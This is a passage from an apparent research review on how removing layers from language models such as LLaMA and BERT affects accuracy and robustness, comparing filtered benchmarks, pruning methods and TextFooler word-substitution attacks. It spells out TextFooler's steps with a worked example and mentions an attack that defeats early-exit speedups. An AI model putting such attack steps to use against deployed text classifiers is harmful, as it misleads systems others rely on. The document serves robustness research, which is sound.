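Here p(x, y) is the probability that phrases x and y occur within ten words of each other, and the denominator is what p(x, y) would be if the phrases were independent. The 2,590 questions that both solvers got wrong became ARC-Challenge, and the rest became ARC-Easy. A question about what a barometer measures went into ARC-Easy, because many web pages state the answer. A question about which property of a mineral can be determined by looking at it (luster) went into ARC-Challenge, because "mineral" occurs unusually often with wrong options such as "hardness".

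The two ARC sets are useful to compare because they share a format and a source and have nearly the same mix of school grades. But every question in ARC-Easy can be solved by at least one shortcut, so it is not a neutral sample of exam questions.

The next table shows the smallest detectable loss on each of these tests as a share of the dense model's margin over guessing, using the same unpaired power calculation as for ANLI. The WinoGrande score comes from *WinoWhat* (2025), and the ANLI score is the one from *MaskPro*.

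| Test | Filtered against | Questions | Chance | Dense LLaMA-2-7B | Smallest detectable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | BERT-Large | about 10,000 | 25% | 76.0% | 3% |
| ARC-Easy | – | 2,376 | 25% | 76.3% | 7% |
| ARC-Challenge | Retrieval and word association | 1,172 | 25% | 46.3% | 27% |
| WinoGrande | Classifiers on RoBERTa vectors | 1,267 | 50% | 69.2% | 27% |
| WSC273 | – | 273 | 50% | 80.6% | 31% |
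| ANLI, all rounds | BERT and RoBERTa | 3,200 | 33.3% | 37.1% | 90% |

### ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge after layer removal

Ding and colleagues report both ARC scores for LLaMA-2-7B with 3, 6, 9 and 12 of its 32 layers removed. The retention figures below, calculated from those scores, are the share of the dense model's margin over 25% that each pruned model keeps. The ± values are rough standard errors that include sampling error in both the dense and the pruned score. They treat the two scores as coming from separate samples, which probably overstates the error somewhat.

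| Layers removed | ARC-Easy accuracy | ARC-Challenge accuracy | ARC-Easy retention | ARC-Challenge retention | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.3% | 46.3% | 100% | 100% | – |
| 3 | 71.6% | 41.0% | 91 ± 2% | 75 ± 8% | 16 ± 9 |
| 6 | 64.7% | 37.3% | 77 ± 2% | 58 ± 8% | 20 ± 8 |
| 9 | 58.2% | 34.0% | 65 ± 2% | 43 ± 7% | 22 ± 7 |
| 12 | 49.4% | 28.8% | 48 ± 2% | 18 ± 6% | 30 ± 7 |

The raw scores give the opposite impression. With 12 layers removed, accuracy fell by 27 points on ARC-Easy and 17 on ARC-Challenge, but the dense model had scored only 21 points above guessing on ARC-Challenge. The gap in retention between the two tests is less than two standard errors with three layers removed and more than four with 12. The four rows are not independent evidence because they all use the same dense scores. If the dense model's ARC-Challenge score was slightly too high by chance,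 every retention figure in that column is too low.

The assumed chance level also matters, because a badly damaged model may not score exactly 25%. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) cut Llama-3.1-8B roughly in half and tested it before any retraining. One width-pruned version scored 22.6% on ARC-Challenge. Using that score as the chance level for ARC-Challenge would shrink the four gaps to between 13 and 21 points.

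The gap depends on which layers are missing. Ding and colleagues' results also cover SLEB, the greedy procedure, and ShortGPT, which uses Block Influence.

| Layers removed | SLEB: Easy | SLEB: Challenge | SLEB: gap | ShortGPT: Easy | ShortGPT: Challenge | ShortGPT: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 70% | 21 ± 9 | 90% | 84% | 5 ± 9 |
| 6 | 82% | 68% | 14 ± 9 | 67% | 61% | 6 ± 8 |
| 9 | 67% | 35% | 32 ± 7 | 45% | 37% | 8 ± 7 |
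| 12 | 39% | 24% | 14 ± 7 | 32% | 24% | 9 ± 7 |

SLEB shows a gap about as large as that of Ding and colleagues' method, though it is erratic. ShortGPT shows no gap that clearly exceeds sampling error, but after nine deletions it retained less than Ding and colleagues' method on both sets. Its gap was small because it had lost so much on ARC-Easy.

### Harder questions without lost robustness

Such a gap can arise even if pruning has no special effect on robustness. Suppose a model reliably answers some questions correctly and picks at random among four options on the rest. The share it answers reliably is then (accuracy − 25%) / 75%, which for dense LLaMA-2-7B is 68% on ARC-Easy and 28% on ARC-Challenge. The ratio of reliable answers to random picks is therefore 2.16 on ARC-Easy and 0.40 on ARC-Challenge.

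Suppose pruning multiplies the odds by the same factor on both sets. This resembles the simplest models of exam scores, in which a weaker student's ability is lower by the same amount on every question. With six layers removed by Ding and colleagues' method, the known share on ARC-Easy is 53%, so the odds are 1.13 and the factor is 0.52. Applying this factor to ARC-Challenge gives odds of 0.21, a known share of 17% and a retention of 60%, compared with an observed retention of 58%.

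| Layers removed | ARC-Challenge retention predicted from ARC-Easy | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 75 ± 8% |
| 6 | 60% | 58 ± 8% |
| 9 | 45% | 43 ± 7% |
| 12 | 29% | 18 ± 6% |

A general loss of ability on a harder set of questions would therefore explain most of the gap. The predictions for SLEB and ShortGPT are also all within two standard errors of the observed values. The methods may still differ, since all four ShortGPT results are above their predictions and all four results from Ding and colleagues' method are below theirs.

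Xu and colleagues trained a 32-layer, 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, deleted half of its layers, and retrained it on 50 billion more tokens. For comparison, they trained a 16-layer model from scratch on the same 250 billion tokens. The pruned model retained 93% of its 32-layer parent's score on ARC-Easy and 74% on ARC-Challenge. The model trained from scratch reached 97% and 78% of the parent's scores. The drop from ARC-Easy to ARC-Challenge was 19 percentage points for both models, although only one had been pruned.

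Retraining could have repaired a loss of robustness in that experiment. Ding and colleagues apparently did not retrain their pruned models, so the table compares each one with the model that has the closest ARC-Easy score among the smaller dense models Xu and colleagues trained from scratch.

| Layers removed from LLaMA-2-7B | Pruned: ARC-Easy | Pruned: ARC-Challenge | Never pruned: ARC-Easy | Never pruned: ARC-Challenge |
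|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71.6% | 41.0% | 70.1% | 36.2% |
| 6 | 64.7% | 37.3% | 65.1% | 33.6% |
| 9 | 58.2% | 34.0% | 56.2% | 27.6% |
| 12 | 49.4% | 28.8% | 49.3% | 26.7% |

The pruned models scored 2 to 6 points higher on ARC-Challenge than never-pruned models with similar ARC-Easy scores. The two groups differ in training data, and perhaps in scoring settings, so the advantage may mean little. But if deleting layers especially hurt performance on the filtered questions, the pruned models should have scored lower.

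### HellaSwag and WSC273

Comparing HellaSwag with ARC-Easy separates the effect of filtering from that of difficulty better than comparing the two ARC tests does. HellaSwag and ARC-Easy both have four options, and the dense model scores almost the same on each, so the main difference is that HellaSwag was adversarially filtered. The table gives retention under Ding and colleagues' method.

| Layers removed | HellaSwag (filtered) | ARC-Easy | WSC273 (unfiltered) |
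|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 91% | 95% |
| 6 | 83% | 77% | 83% |
| 9 | 65% | 65% | 66% |
| 12 | 42% | 48% | 37% |

Pruned models show no consistent extra loss on HellaSwag. With ShortGPT, HellaSwag scores held up better than ARC-Easy scores at every pruning depth, for example 61% against 45% after nine layers were deleted. However, continuing a story draws on different abilities than recalling school science, and this difference could hide a modest effect of the filter.

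WSC273 tracks HellaSwag closely, but its standard errors are 10 to 11 points, so the agreement is weak evidence. Sakaguchi and colleagues also cite earlier work that found word-association cues, a type of shortcut, in 13.5% of WSC273 problems.

### WinoGrande beside an unfiltered test

Ding and colleagues do not report WinoGrande, and no pruning study in the sources here reports it alongside WSC273, its natural counterpart. The closest comparison is in the linear-repair study by Yun and colleagues, which reports WinoGrande and COPA, an unfiltered two-option test about causes and effects. The table shows accuracy on LLaMA-3.1-8B before and after removing 7 of its 32 layers, without repair. RTE, which tests whether one text follows from another, and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, were not adversarially filtered either.

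| Layers chosen by | WinoGrande | COPA | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | RTE | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 73.6% | 87.0% | 53.4% | 81.2% | 69.7% | 82.1% |
| ShortGPT | 68.4% | 80.0% | 42.2% | 58.3% | 69.7% | 62.0% |
| Shortened LLaMA | 54.2% | 77.0% | 33.1% | 61.3% | 51.6% | 43.8% |

When pruned with Shortened LLaMA, the model retained 18% of its margin on WinoGrande and 73% on COPA, a gap of 55 points. With ShortGPT, it retained 78% and 81%. All the COPA scores are whole percentages, which suggests the test had only 100 questions, so each gap has a standard error of about 15 points. The difference between the methods is still too large to attribute to sampling error.

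Difficulty alone explains these results less well. The two pruned models scored within three points of each other on ARC-Easy but nine points apart on ARC-Challenge. The equal-odds calculation predicts ARC-Challenge retention of 42% for Shortened LLaMA and 37% for ShortGPT, but the observed values were 29% and 60%. Removing different layers therefore damages different abilities, which a single measure of overall ability does not capture.

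But the extra damage under Shortened LLaMA also appeared on unfiltered tests. The model fell close to guessing on RTE and below 50% on BoolQ, while ShortGPT left the RTE score unchanged. The model lost something that several kinds of test require, which may or may not be resistance to shortcuts. The two methods also don't always produce different results. On LLaMA-2-7B, Shortened LLaMA and ShortGPT removed the same layers when deleting six or nine, so their ARC gaps were identical in those cases.

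Repairing a pruned model can also reverse the gap. LLM-Streamline, which removes a block of consecutive layers, left LLaMA-3.1-8B with about 30% of its margin on both WinoGrande and COPA. Fitting a single matrix at the cut raised that to 91% on WinoGrande and 70% on COPA. Much of the loss on WinoGrande, the filtered test, could evidently be recovered without retraining the model on harder text.

### Filters aimed at older models

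Larger models may not need the shortcuts that an old filter removed, or may use others that it missed. Zellers and colleagues expected this and argued that benchmarks must evolve with the models. BERT-Large scored 47.3% on HellaSwag after training on it, while LLaMA-2-7B scores 76.0% without that training. The best system in 2019 reached 79.1% on WinoGrande, and *WinoWhat* lists 87.5% for GPT-4. Another system had reached 91.2% by 2022, but *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* does not consider this much progress in commonsense reasoning.

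The ARC filter was narrow. Clark and colleagues found that when the retrieval solver searched a different collection of text, its score on ARC-Challenge rose from near zero to about the level of guessing. In *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* (2018), Boratko, Padigela and colleagues found that the science text released with ARC often contains enough to answer a Challenge question even when simple retrieval returns irrelevant sentences. A question can therefore pass the filter because the fact it needs is hard to look up, even if the question contains no misleading cue.

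ARC-Challenge is still harder than ARC-Easy for modern models, and dense LLaMA-2-7B scores 30 points lower on it. But if its questions steered weak models toward wrong answers, badly damaged models should score well below the 25% expected from guessing. Xu and colleagues tested three versions of Llama-3.1-8B that were cut by half and not retrained. These scored between 22.6% and 25.5% on ARC-Challenge and between 30.3% and 36.8% on ARC-Easy. The lowest ARC-Challenge score is only about two standard errors below 25%, so for models like these the set seems to be mainly hard and only weakly adversarial.

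WinoGrande allows a more direct test, because Sakaguchi and colleagues released the roughly 31,000 questions that their filter removed. A researcher could score a dense model and its pruned version on both the kept and the removed questions, then compare only questions on which the dense model was equally confident. A larger drop in accuracy on the kept questions would suggest that pruning had reduced robustness, since format, source and difficulty would be roughly constant. But the removed questions were published as extra training data, so the researcher would first have to check that the dense model had not already learned them.

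## Word-substitution attacks on shortened language models

ANLI and the filtered tests are collections of items that older models got wrong, whereas a word-substitution attack searches for weaknesses in the model under test. It starts from a text that the model classifies correctly and swaps words for near-synonyms until the model's answer changes. If deleting layers creates a new weakness, such an attack may find it where a fixed test would not. Nearly all the relevant experiments used BERT and its relatives, which are encoders. They read a whole text at once and, after fine-tuning on a task, return a label rather than generating text as LLaMA does.

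### How the attack works

Most of these experiments used TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues published in 2020. It needs only the probabilities that a model assigns to each label, with no access to the weights. Coalson, Ritter and colleagues (2023), in *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown*, describe its steps:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the correct label falls.
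2. Rank the words by this fall, leaving out function words such as "the" and "when".
3. For the highest-ranked word, collect near-synonyms with the same part of speech. Discard any that change the meaning of the text too much, as judged by a separate sentence-similarity model.
4. Try the remaining candidates. If any of them changes the model's answer, stop and return the one closest in meaning to the original. If none does, keep the one that does the most damage and move on to the next word.

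The score in the first step, as *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) writes it, is

I(w) = p(correct label | text) − p(correct label | text without w)

Suppose a model gives a 95% probability that a review calling a film "tedious and predictable" is negative. Removing "tedious" lowers the probability to 70%, and removing "predictable" lowers it to 85%, so the attack replaces "tedious" first. Changing it to "wearisome" might lower the probability to 60%, and then changing "predictable" to "foreseeable" might lower it to 45%. The model now classifies the review as positive, though a reader would still see it as negative.

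### Accuracy under attack and success rate

After-attack accuracy is the share of all items that the model gets right after the attack. The attack success rate is the share of correct answers that the attack flips, but papers calculate it differently. *Differential Robustness* divides the number of flipped answers by the number of all test items. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) appears to divide by only the number of items that the model first got right. It reports a success rate of 66.7% for TextFooler, which cut a BERT model's accuracy from 78.0% to 26.0%. Dividing by all test items would give 52%.

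The choice matters for pruned models because they usually start with fewer correct answers. In this invented example, each model faces 1,000 items.

| Model | Correct before | Flipped | After-attack accuracy | Success rate, initially correct items | Success rate, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 800 | 600 | 20% | 75% | 60% |
| Pruned | 500 | 350 | 15% | 70% | 35% |

The pruned model looks less robust by after-attack accuracy but more robust by either success rate. Even the first success rate may overstate its robustness, since the 500 items it still gets right are probably the easier ones. It would be fairer to attack both models only on items that both initially answer correctly.

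Chance correction doesn't help here, because an attack can push accuracy well below the level of guessing. A useless model that answers "neutral" to every item can also look very robust, because no change of wording affects its answer or its score. Any report of an attack on a heavily pruned model should therefore include the clean accuracy for each label.

### Why fixed tests may miss new weaknesses

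Adversarial GLUE (AdvGLUE) is a fixed test built partly from word-substitution attacks. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) applied 14 attack methods, including TextFooler, to five standard language-understanding tasks. They generated each example against one of three models (BERT, RoBERTa or a RoBERTa ensemble) and kept those that also fooled the other two. ELECTRA-large, which was not one of the three, averaged 93.2 on the ordinary tasks and 41.7 on AdvGLUE.

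This filter selects weaknesses that BERT and RoBERTa share, so AdvGLUE, like ANLI, may miss weaknesses that appear only when layers are removed from a LLaMA model.

An advantage of fixed tests is that people can check the items. Wang and colleagues found that at least four of five annotators chose the original label for only about 10% of the generated examples. The rest had changed meaning or become ambiguous. Automatic attacks count many such examples as successes, so they probably exaggerate how fragile models are. This distorts comparisons between a dense and a pruned model less, provided that invalid edits are about equally common for both.

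### Half-depth BERT

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, compared several ways of compressing a 12-layer BERT model for MNLI, the ordinary inference test, and attacked the compressed models with TextFooler. The simplest method apparently kept the bottom six layers and fine-tuned them on the task's labels. "Pure distillation" started from the same six layers but trained them to match the 12-layer model's probabilities. BERT-of-Theseus gradually replaced the original layers with fewer substitutes during training.

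| Model | Layers | MNLI accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Queries per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 12 | 84.5% | 8.1% | 89.6 |
| Cut and fine-tuned | 6 | 81.1% | 4.4% | 78.0 |
| Pure distillation | 6 | 81.1% | 6.2% | 80.1 |
| DistilBERT | 6 | 82.4% | 5.9% | 80.8 |
| TinyBERT | 6 | 82.7% | 6.7% | 82.1 |
| BERT-PKD (distilled) | 6 | 81.3% | 6.4% | 81.9 |
| BERT-of-Theseus | 6 | 81.8% | 8.3% | 89.7 |
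| Attention heads removed | 12 | 80.9% | 9.1% | 90.5 |

The second and third rows come closest to separating the effect of depth from that of distillation. Both models have six layers, the same starting weights and the same ordinary accuracy. Removing layers and fine-tuning lowered after-attack accuracy by 3.7 points, and distillation recovered about half of that. All four distilled models did better than the fine-tuned one and worse than the original. Distillation therefore seems to have helped, so it is probably not why DistilBERT is less robust.

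Some of the 3.7-point drop may come from the cut model's extra fine-tuning rather than its missing layers. When Xu, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the model that had fewer attention heads but all 12 layers, its after-attack accuracy fell from 9.1% to 7.2%. Training the same model by distillation gave 8.3%. If fine-tuning also lowers a six-layer model's accuracy by 1.9 points, it would account for about half of the drop. The paper does not include the right control, a 12-layer BERT with the same additional fine-tuning.

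BERT-of-Theseus matched the original with half the layers, so having fewer layers does not necessarily make a model less resistant to this attack. On SST-2, a test of sentiment in film reviews, a distilled six-layer model scored 7.2% under attack, compared with 7.5% for the original.

All these differences are small because TextFooler had already defeated the original model on most items. The paper doesn't report how many items were attacked. If there were 1,000, the 3.7-point loss would be about 3.4 standard errors, but the 1.8-point gain from distillation would be only 1.8 standard errors. A weaker attack, such as one that limits how many words can change, would leave the original model with higher accuracy, so the effect of removing layers could be clearer.

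### Early exit

Early-exit models keep all their layers but stop partway through when an answer seems settled. In *BERT Loses Patience*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2020) attached a classifier to each of the 12 layers of ALBERT, a BERT variant whose layers share weights. Their method stops when the predicted label has stayed the same for a set number of layers, called the patience. Their main experiments used a patience of six, which means seven classifiers in a row must agree, so the model always runs at least seven layers. They compared this method with Shallow-Deep, which stops as soon as one classifier is confident enough.

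| After-attack accuracy under TextFooler | SNLI | MNLI | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, all layers | 5.5% | 9.8% | 7.3% |
| Shallow-Deep | 9.2% | 15.4% | 11.4% |
| Patience-based exit | 19.3% | 30.2% | 18.1% |

Ordinary accuracy stayed within three points of the full model's in every case, and patience-based exit slightly improved it. Zhou and colleagues link the full model's vulnerability partly to "overthinking", in which later layers replace correct answers from earlier layers with wrong ones. This would suggest that removing late layers could make a model more robust.

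The comparison by Zhou and colleagues suggests that the robustness gain came from something other than skipping computation. Shallow-Deep skipped more computation than patience-based exit on ordinary tests, running 1.95 times as fast as the full model against 1.57 times, but it gained much less robustness. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacker having to fool several classifiers at once. Deleting layers doesn't add classifiers, so it wouldn't give a model this protection. They also built six-layer and nine-layer ALBERT models with a single classifier, but reported only their ordinary accuracy. Results for these models under attack would have isolated the effect of depth.

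In a later test by Coalson and colleagues, TextFooler cut the accuracy of patience-based exit on MNLI from 83% to 25%, close to the earlier result. Their other results fit the committee explanation less well. On QNLI, a question-answering test, accuracy fell from 91% to 33% with patience-based exit but only from 88% to 78% with DeeBERT, which exits when a single classifier is confident. The two methods used different base models (ALBERT and BERT), so this comparison doesn't show whether the explanation is wrong.

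Coalson and colleagues also adapted TextFooler to push every early classifier towards uncertainty, so that the model has to run nearly all its layers. This removed most of the reduction in computation from exiting early. A model with its layers permanently deleted is immune to this attack because it runs the same layers for every input.

### DistilBERT on ANLI

Williams and colleagues tested DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa, distilled models with half their parents' layers, on the ANLI development items. All the models had trained on ANLI's training set and older inference data. They report the average probability the models gave the correct label, not accuracy. The ranges below cover six categories of item, such as those that depend on numbers.

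| Model | Average probability of the correct label |
|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.24–0.40 |
| DistilBERT | 0.21–0.25 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.31–0.40 |
| DistilRoBERTa | 0.32–0.38 |

DistilBERT scored lower than BERT in five of the six categories and the same in the other, and its confidence was higher. DistilRoBERTa's results were close to RoBERTa's. Halving the depth had no consistent effect, and because both shortened models were also distilled, these results cannot separate the effect of removing layers from that of distillation. DistilBERT's scores are also well below the 0.33 expected from guessing on balanced labels, which is surprising for a model trained on ANLI and makes its gap from BERT hard to interpret.

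### The retained-knowledge hypothesis

*Towards Robust Pruning* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a pruned model's robustness is proportional to how much knowledge it retains from pre-training. A model resists a synonym swap if it represents the two words similarly, and it learned those similarities in pre-training. The paper argues that if pruning destroys these similarities, the substitute becomes little more than an arbitrary number to the model.

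Their method therefore tries to preserve each layer's output. For a layer with weights W and input X, it looks for sparse weights Ŵ that minimize

‖WX − ŴX‖²

Li and colleagues' pruning method removes one weight at a time and adjusts the others to compensate. Each later layer takes its input from the layers already pruned, so it can correct some of their accumulated error. They report that the method balances accuracy, robustness and sparsity better than earlier methods on three BERT classification tasks.

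The method removes individual weights but keeps every layer, so its success is not evidence that a model can lose whole layers and stay robust. A deleted layer has no remaining weights to adjust. The nearest equivalent in depth pruning is the matrix that Yun and colleagues fitted where layers were removed, to approximate the missing updates. If the hypothesis is right, this matrix should make a model harder to attack as well as more accurate, but Yun and colleagues tested only accuracy.

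Some evidence also counts against a simple version of the hypothesis. Xu, Zhou and colleagues measured how closely each compressed model's probabilities matched those of the original BERT, on a scale where 100 is identical. Pure distillation scored 89.5 and BERT-of-Theseus 82.5, yet BERT-of-Theseus was more robust. The original model with its weights rounded to eight bits, without retraining, scored only 80.8 but had by far the highest after-attack accuracy, 40.2%. Matching outputs on ordinary text differs from retaining knowledge, but to be useful, the hypothesis would need a measure of knowledge independent of the attack results.

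### Generative models

No published study appears to have run a word-substitution attack on a generative LLM with whole layers removed, although such attacks are feasible on compressed generative models. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) attacked 12 models on programming tasks before and after quantization, which stores weights at lower precision. Models with 1 to 3 billion parameters generally resisted word-level attacks better after quantization. Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025), in *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models*, report that pruned models had poor adversarial robustness on GSM-Plus, a fixed set of altered maths problems. However, those models had individual weights removed, not whole layers, and the score of one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, had already fallen from 83% to 52% on the ordinary maths test GSM8K.

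The closest work on layer removal is *PIP* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which prunes LLaMA models. It makes small spelling changes that alter a sentence's meaning, such as "host" to "ghost", and repeatedly deletes the layer whose gradients (the changes that training would make to its weights) differ least between the two versions. Cao and colleagues use "robustness" to mean a model's ability to tell the two sentences apart, whereas TextFooler tests whether a model gives the same answer when the meaning has not changed. Cao and colleagues evaluate the pruned models on seven standard accuracy tests and perplexity, but not against any attack.

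The BERT results may be a poor guide to how well a layer-pruned LLM would withstand an attack. The six-layer BERT models were all trained on the task after their layers were removed, whereas researchers often test layer-pruned LLMs without retraining them. The best layers to remove also differ. According to *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024), earlier work found that dropping the last layers works best for BERT-like models, while the final layer is essential in LLMs that generate text. Fine-tuning may create part of the vulnerability, because it teaches a classifier to rely on particular words in its training data. An LLM that answers from a prompt has not had that training, so its vulnerability before pruning and the effect of removing layers could both be different.

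## Removing layers compared with narrowing them

In BERT experiments by Xu, Zhou and colleagues, TextFooler did more damage to a model cut to half its layers and fine-tuned than to one with attention heads removed, though the two were about equally accurate on ordinary MNLI items. This favours keeping the layers, but the models differed in size because head pruning leaves the feed-forward sublayers whole. Comparisons on large language models match sizes better, but the ones below use perplexity and fixed tests instead of attacks. Their results conflict, and much of the conflict seems to come from differences in calibration data, recovery training and pruning method.

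### Pruning without recovery training

Ding and colleagues compared their Shapley-based depth pruning with three width-pruning methods on LLaMA-2-7B. LLM-Pruner uses gradients to decide which attention heads and feed-forward neurons to remove, Wanda-sp uses the size of their weights and inputs, and FLAP uses how much their activations fluctuate. At the most severe pruning level, the depth-pruned model had 4.31 billion parameters and the width-pruned ones had between 4.28 and 4.36 billion. The depth-pruned model's perplexity on the Penn Treebank was 105.2. Ding and colleagues report that depth pruning beat width pruning at every size, but they give no perplexities for the width methods in their text. They describe only Wanda-sp and LLM-Pruner as far worse at this size, so FLAP may have come closer.

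One depth method won this comparison, and the other three did much worse. With 12 layers removed, perplexity on the same text was 135 for SLEB, 295 for ShortGPT and 487 for Shortened LLaMA. A width-pruned model with a perplexity of 200 would beat ShortGPT and Shortened LLaMA but lose to the other two depth methods.

Ding and colleagues list SliceGPT, a width method, among their depth baselines, so the tables also contain an unintended comparison between depth and width. SliceGPT uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the residual stream varies least on calibration text, then deletes them. Accuracy below is the average over nine ordinary and filtered tests.

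| Layers removed | Parameters, depth / SliceGPT | Perplexity, depth / SliceGPT | Accuracy, depth / SliceGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.13 / 6.11 billion | 53.8 / 131.4 | 57.8% / 44.3% |
| 6 | 5.52 / 5.29 billion | 61.9 / 219.2 | 52.3% / 38.7% |
| 9 | 4.92 / 4.89 billion | 77.0 / 293.8 | 46.9% / 36.5% |
| 12 | 4.31 / 4.50 billion | 105.2 / 365.7 | 39.5% / 34.4% |

SliceGPT did worse at every size, even in the last row, where it had more parameters. But too little calibration data probably handicapped it. Ding and colleagues gave every method the same ten passages. If SliceGPT was calibrated on no more than the 1,280 tokens that their own method used, the data could vary in at most 1,280 directions. SliceGPT keeps about 3,280 of the 4,096 directions at its mildest setting, so about 2,000 of them would have been chosen without any guidance from the data.

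*From LLMs to LRMs* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much calibration data SliceGPT needs. With a fifth of the model removed, average accuracy on seven tests rose from 54.8% with 128 calibration examples to 60.3% with 1,024, then levelled off.

SliceGPT was also a baseline for the ANLI test, so the ANLI figure may contain the same accidental comparison. The text gives no ANLI score for SliceGPT, and a gap of a few points on one round would be within sampling error anyway.

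### Distillation after pruning

Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA found the opposite when they trained the pruned models at length. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, they cut Llama-3.1-8B to about 4.5 billion parameters in two ways and called the results Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B. They first adapted the dense model to the new training data, then trained each pruned model on 94 billion tokens to reproduce the dense model's output probabilities.

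| | Dense | Depth-pruned | Width-pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 16 | 32 |
| Hidden dimension | 4,096 | 4,096 | 3,072 |
| Feed-forward width | 14,336 | 14,336 | 9,216 |
| Parameters in the layers | 6.98 billion | 3.49 billion | 3.73 billion |
| MMLU | 65.3% | 58.7% | 60.5% |
| HellaSwag | 81.8% | 73.2% | 76.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 57.9% | 52.6% | 55.6% |
| WinoGrande | 77.3% | 72.1% | 73.5% |
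| GSM8K (maths problems) | 48.6% | 16.8% | 41.2% |

The width-pruned model did better on every test, with by far the largest gap, 24 points, on GSM8K. However, a smaller hidden dimension also shrinks the vocabulary tables, so at the same total size the width-pruned model had about 7% more parameters in its layers than the depth-pruned model. That difference seems too small to explain the GSM8K gap, but it could explain part of the gap of about two points on MMLU.

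Sreenivas and colleagues trained both models further, first on maths and code examples, then on general instructions, and finally on preferences between answers. This reduced the width-pruned model's lead on GSM8K to 8.7 points (79.8% against 71.1%). The depth-pruned model moved slightly ahead on MMLU (61.2% against 59.9%) and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (32.6% against 30.4%). The width-pruned model kept a lead of 12.8 points on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions.

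Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, fine-tuned the public depth-pruned model on answers generated by an unpruned model and retested it. It scored 23.9% on GSM8K. They report this as 49.2% retention, which implies a score of 48.6% before pruning, the figure for the base Llama-3.1-8B. Retention would be 30% if measured against the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 79.3% in their other experiments.

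The retest provides little evidence about how removing layers compares with narrowing them, because Shrestha and colleagues did not apply the same procedure to the width-pruned model. Sreenivas and colleagues reached 71.1% from the same distilled model with more extensive tuning, so 23.9% is not a ceiling. Shrestha and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive.

### Matched calibration and recovery data

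Ding, Zhao and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison of four methods that remove layers and two that narrow them. They tested these on two relatives of Llama-3.1-8B, the instruction-following model Tulu 3 and a reasoning model that writes out long chains of steps before it answers. For each pruned model, they used data from its original fine-tuning for both calibration and LoRA retraining. This keeps a mismatch in the data from affecting one pruning method more than another.

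The table gives average scores with 20% and 40% of the model removed. The classification and generation scores come from the instruction-following model, and the reasoning scores come from the reasoning model. Shortened-PPL and Shortened-Taylor are versions of Shortened LLaMA; the first ranks layers by perplexity and the second by a gradient-based estimate of the damage from removing each one.

| Method | Type | Classification, 20% / 40% | Generation, 20% / 40% | Reasoning, 20% / 40% |
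|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.2 | 62.4 | 35.7 |
| SLEB | Depth | 66.7 / 55.8 | 49.1 / 27.3 | 19.9 / 8.5 |
| ShortGPT | Depth | 66.4 / 56.1 | 49.4 / 22.7 | 20.3 / 4.6 |
| Shortened-PPL | Depth | 64.5 / 52.0 | 37.8 / 22.6 | 20.5 / 3.3 |
| Shortened-Taylor | Depth | 69.0 / 59.0 | 56.1 / 38.4 | 19.9 / 4.6 |
| LLM-Pruner | Width | 62.2 / 50.1 | 44.2 / 27.0 | 17.1 / 4.7 |
| SliceGPT | Width | 66.7 / 52.9 | 52.9 / 45.6 | 18.5 / 11.3 |

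Ding, Zhao and colleagues conclude that depth pruning is better for classification and width pruning is more robust for generation and reasoning. Here "robust" means that scores fall less as pruning gets heavier. With 40% removed, the average relative loss on generation was 56% for the depth methods and 42% for the width methods.

Width pruning's lead comes entirely from SliceGPT. LLM-Pruner, the other width method, scored about the same on generation as SLEB, a depth method, and well below Shortened-Taylor, another depth method. On reasoning, most of SliceGPT's lead at 40% pruning comes from one set of maths problems, MATH-500, where it scored 29.0% and no depth method scored above 4.4%. Because only two width methods were tested, their average mostly reflects which two the researchers chose.

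SliceGPT also did much better here than in the comparison without recovery training. This time it had suitable calibration data and LoRA training, and with 20% removed it matched SLEB and ShortGPT on classification. Its worse results in the earlier comparison were therefore probably due more to how it was calibrated than to narrowing itself.

### Filtered tests

These studies report scores on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge, so they allow a rough comparison of robustness to adversarially filtered questions. After distillation, the depth-pruned Minitron retained 84% of the dense model's margin over guessing on MMLU, which is not filtered, and 81 to 85% on the three filtered tests. The width-pruned version retained 88% on MMLU and 86 to 93% on the filtered tests. Narrowing preserved more ability overall, but neither model lost noticeably more on filtered questions than on MMLU.

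Sreenivas and colleagues chose which 16 layers to remove by testing candidates on WinoGrande, so the depth-pruned model's score on that test is less independent than its other scores and may be inflated. It was still lower than the width-pruned model's score.

The next table applies the same correction to the instruction-following model of Ding, Zhao and colleagues. The first four numeric columns show retention with 20% of the model removed. The last two show the ARC gap, which is retention on ARC-Easy minus retention on ARC-Challenge.

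| Method | Type | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | ARC-Challenge | ARC gap, 20% removed | ARC gap, 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLEB | Depth | 86% | 86% | 83% | 63% | 22 | 31 |
| ShortGPT | Depth | 87% | 87% | 93% | 73% | 15 | 19 |
| Shortened-PPL | Depth | 86% | 79% | 52% | 63% | 22 | 39 |
| Shortened-Taylor | Depth | 89% | 91% | 97% | 79% | 9 | 22 |
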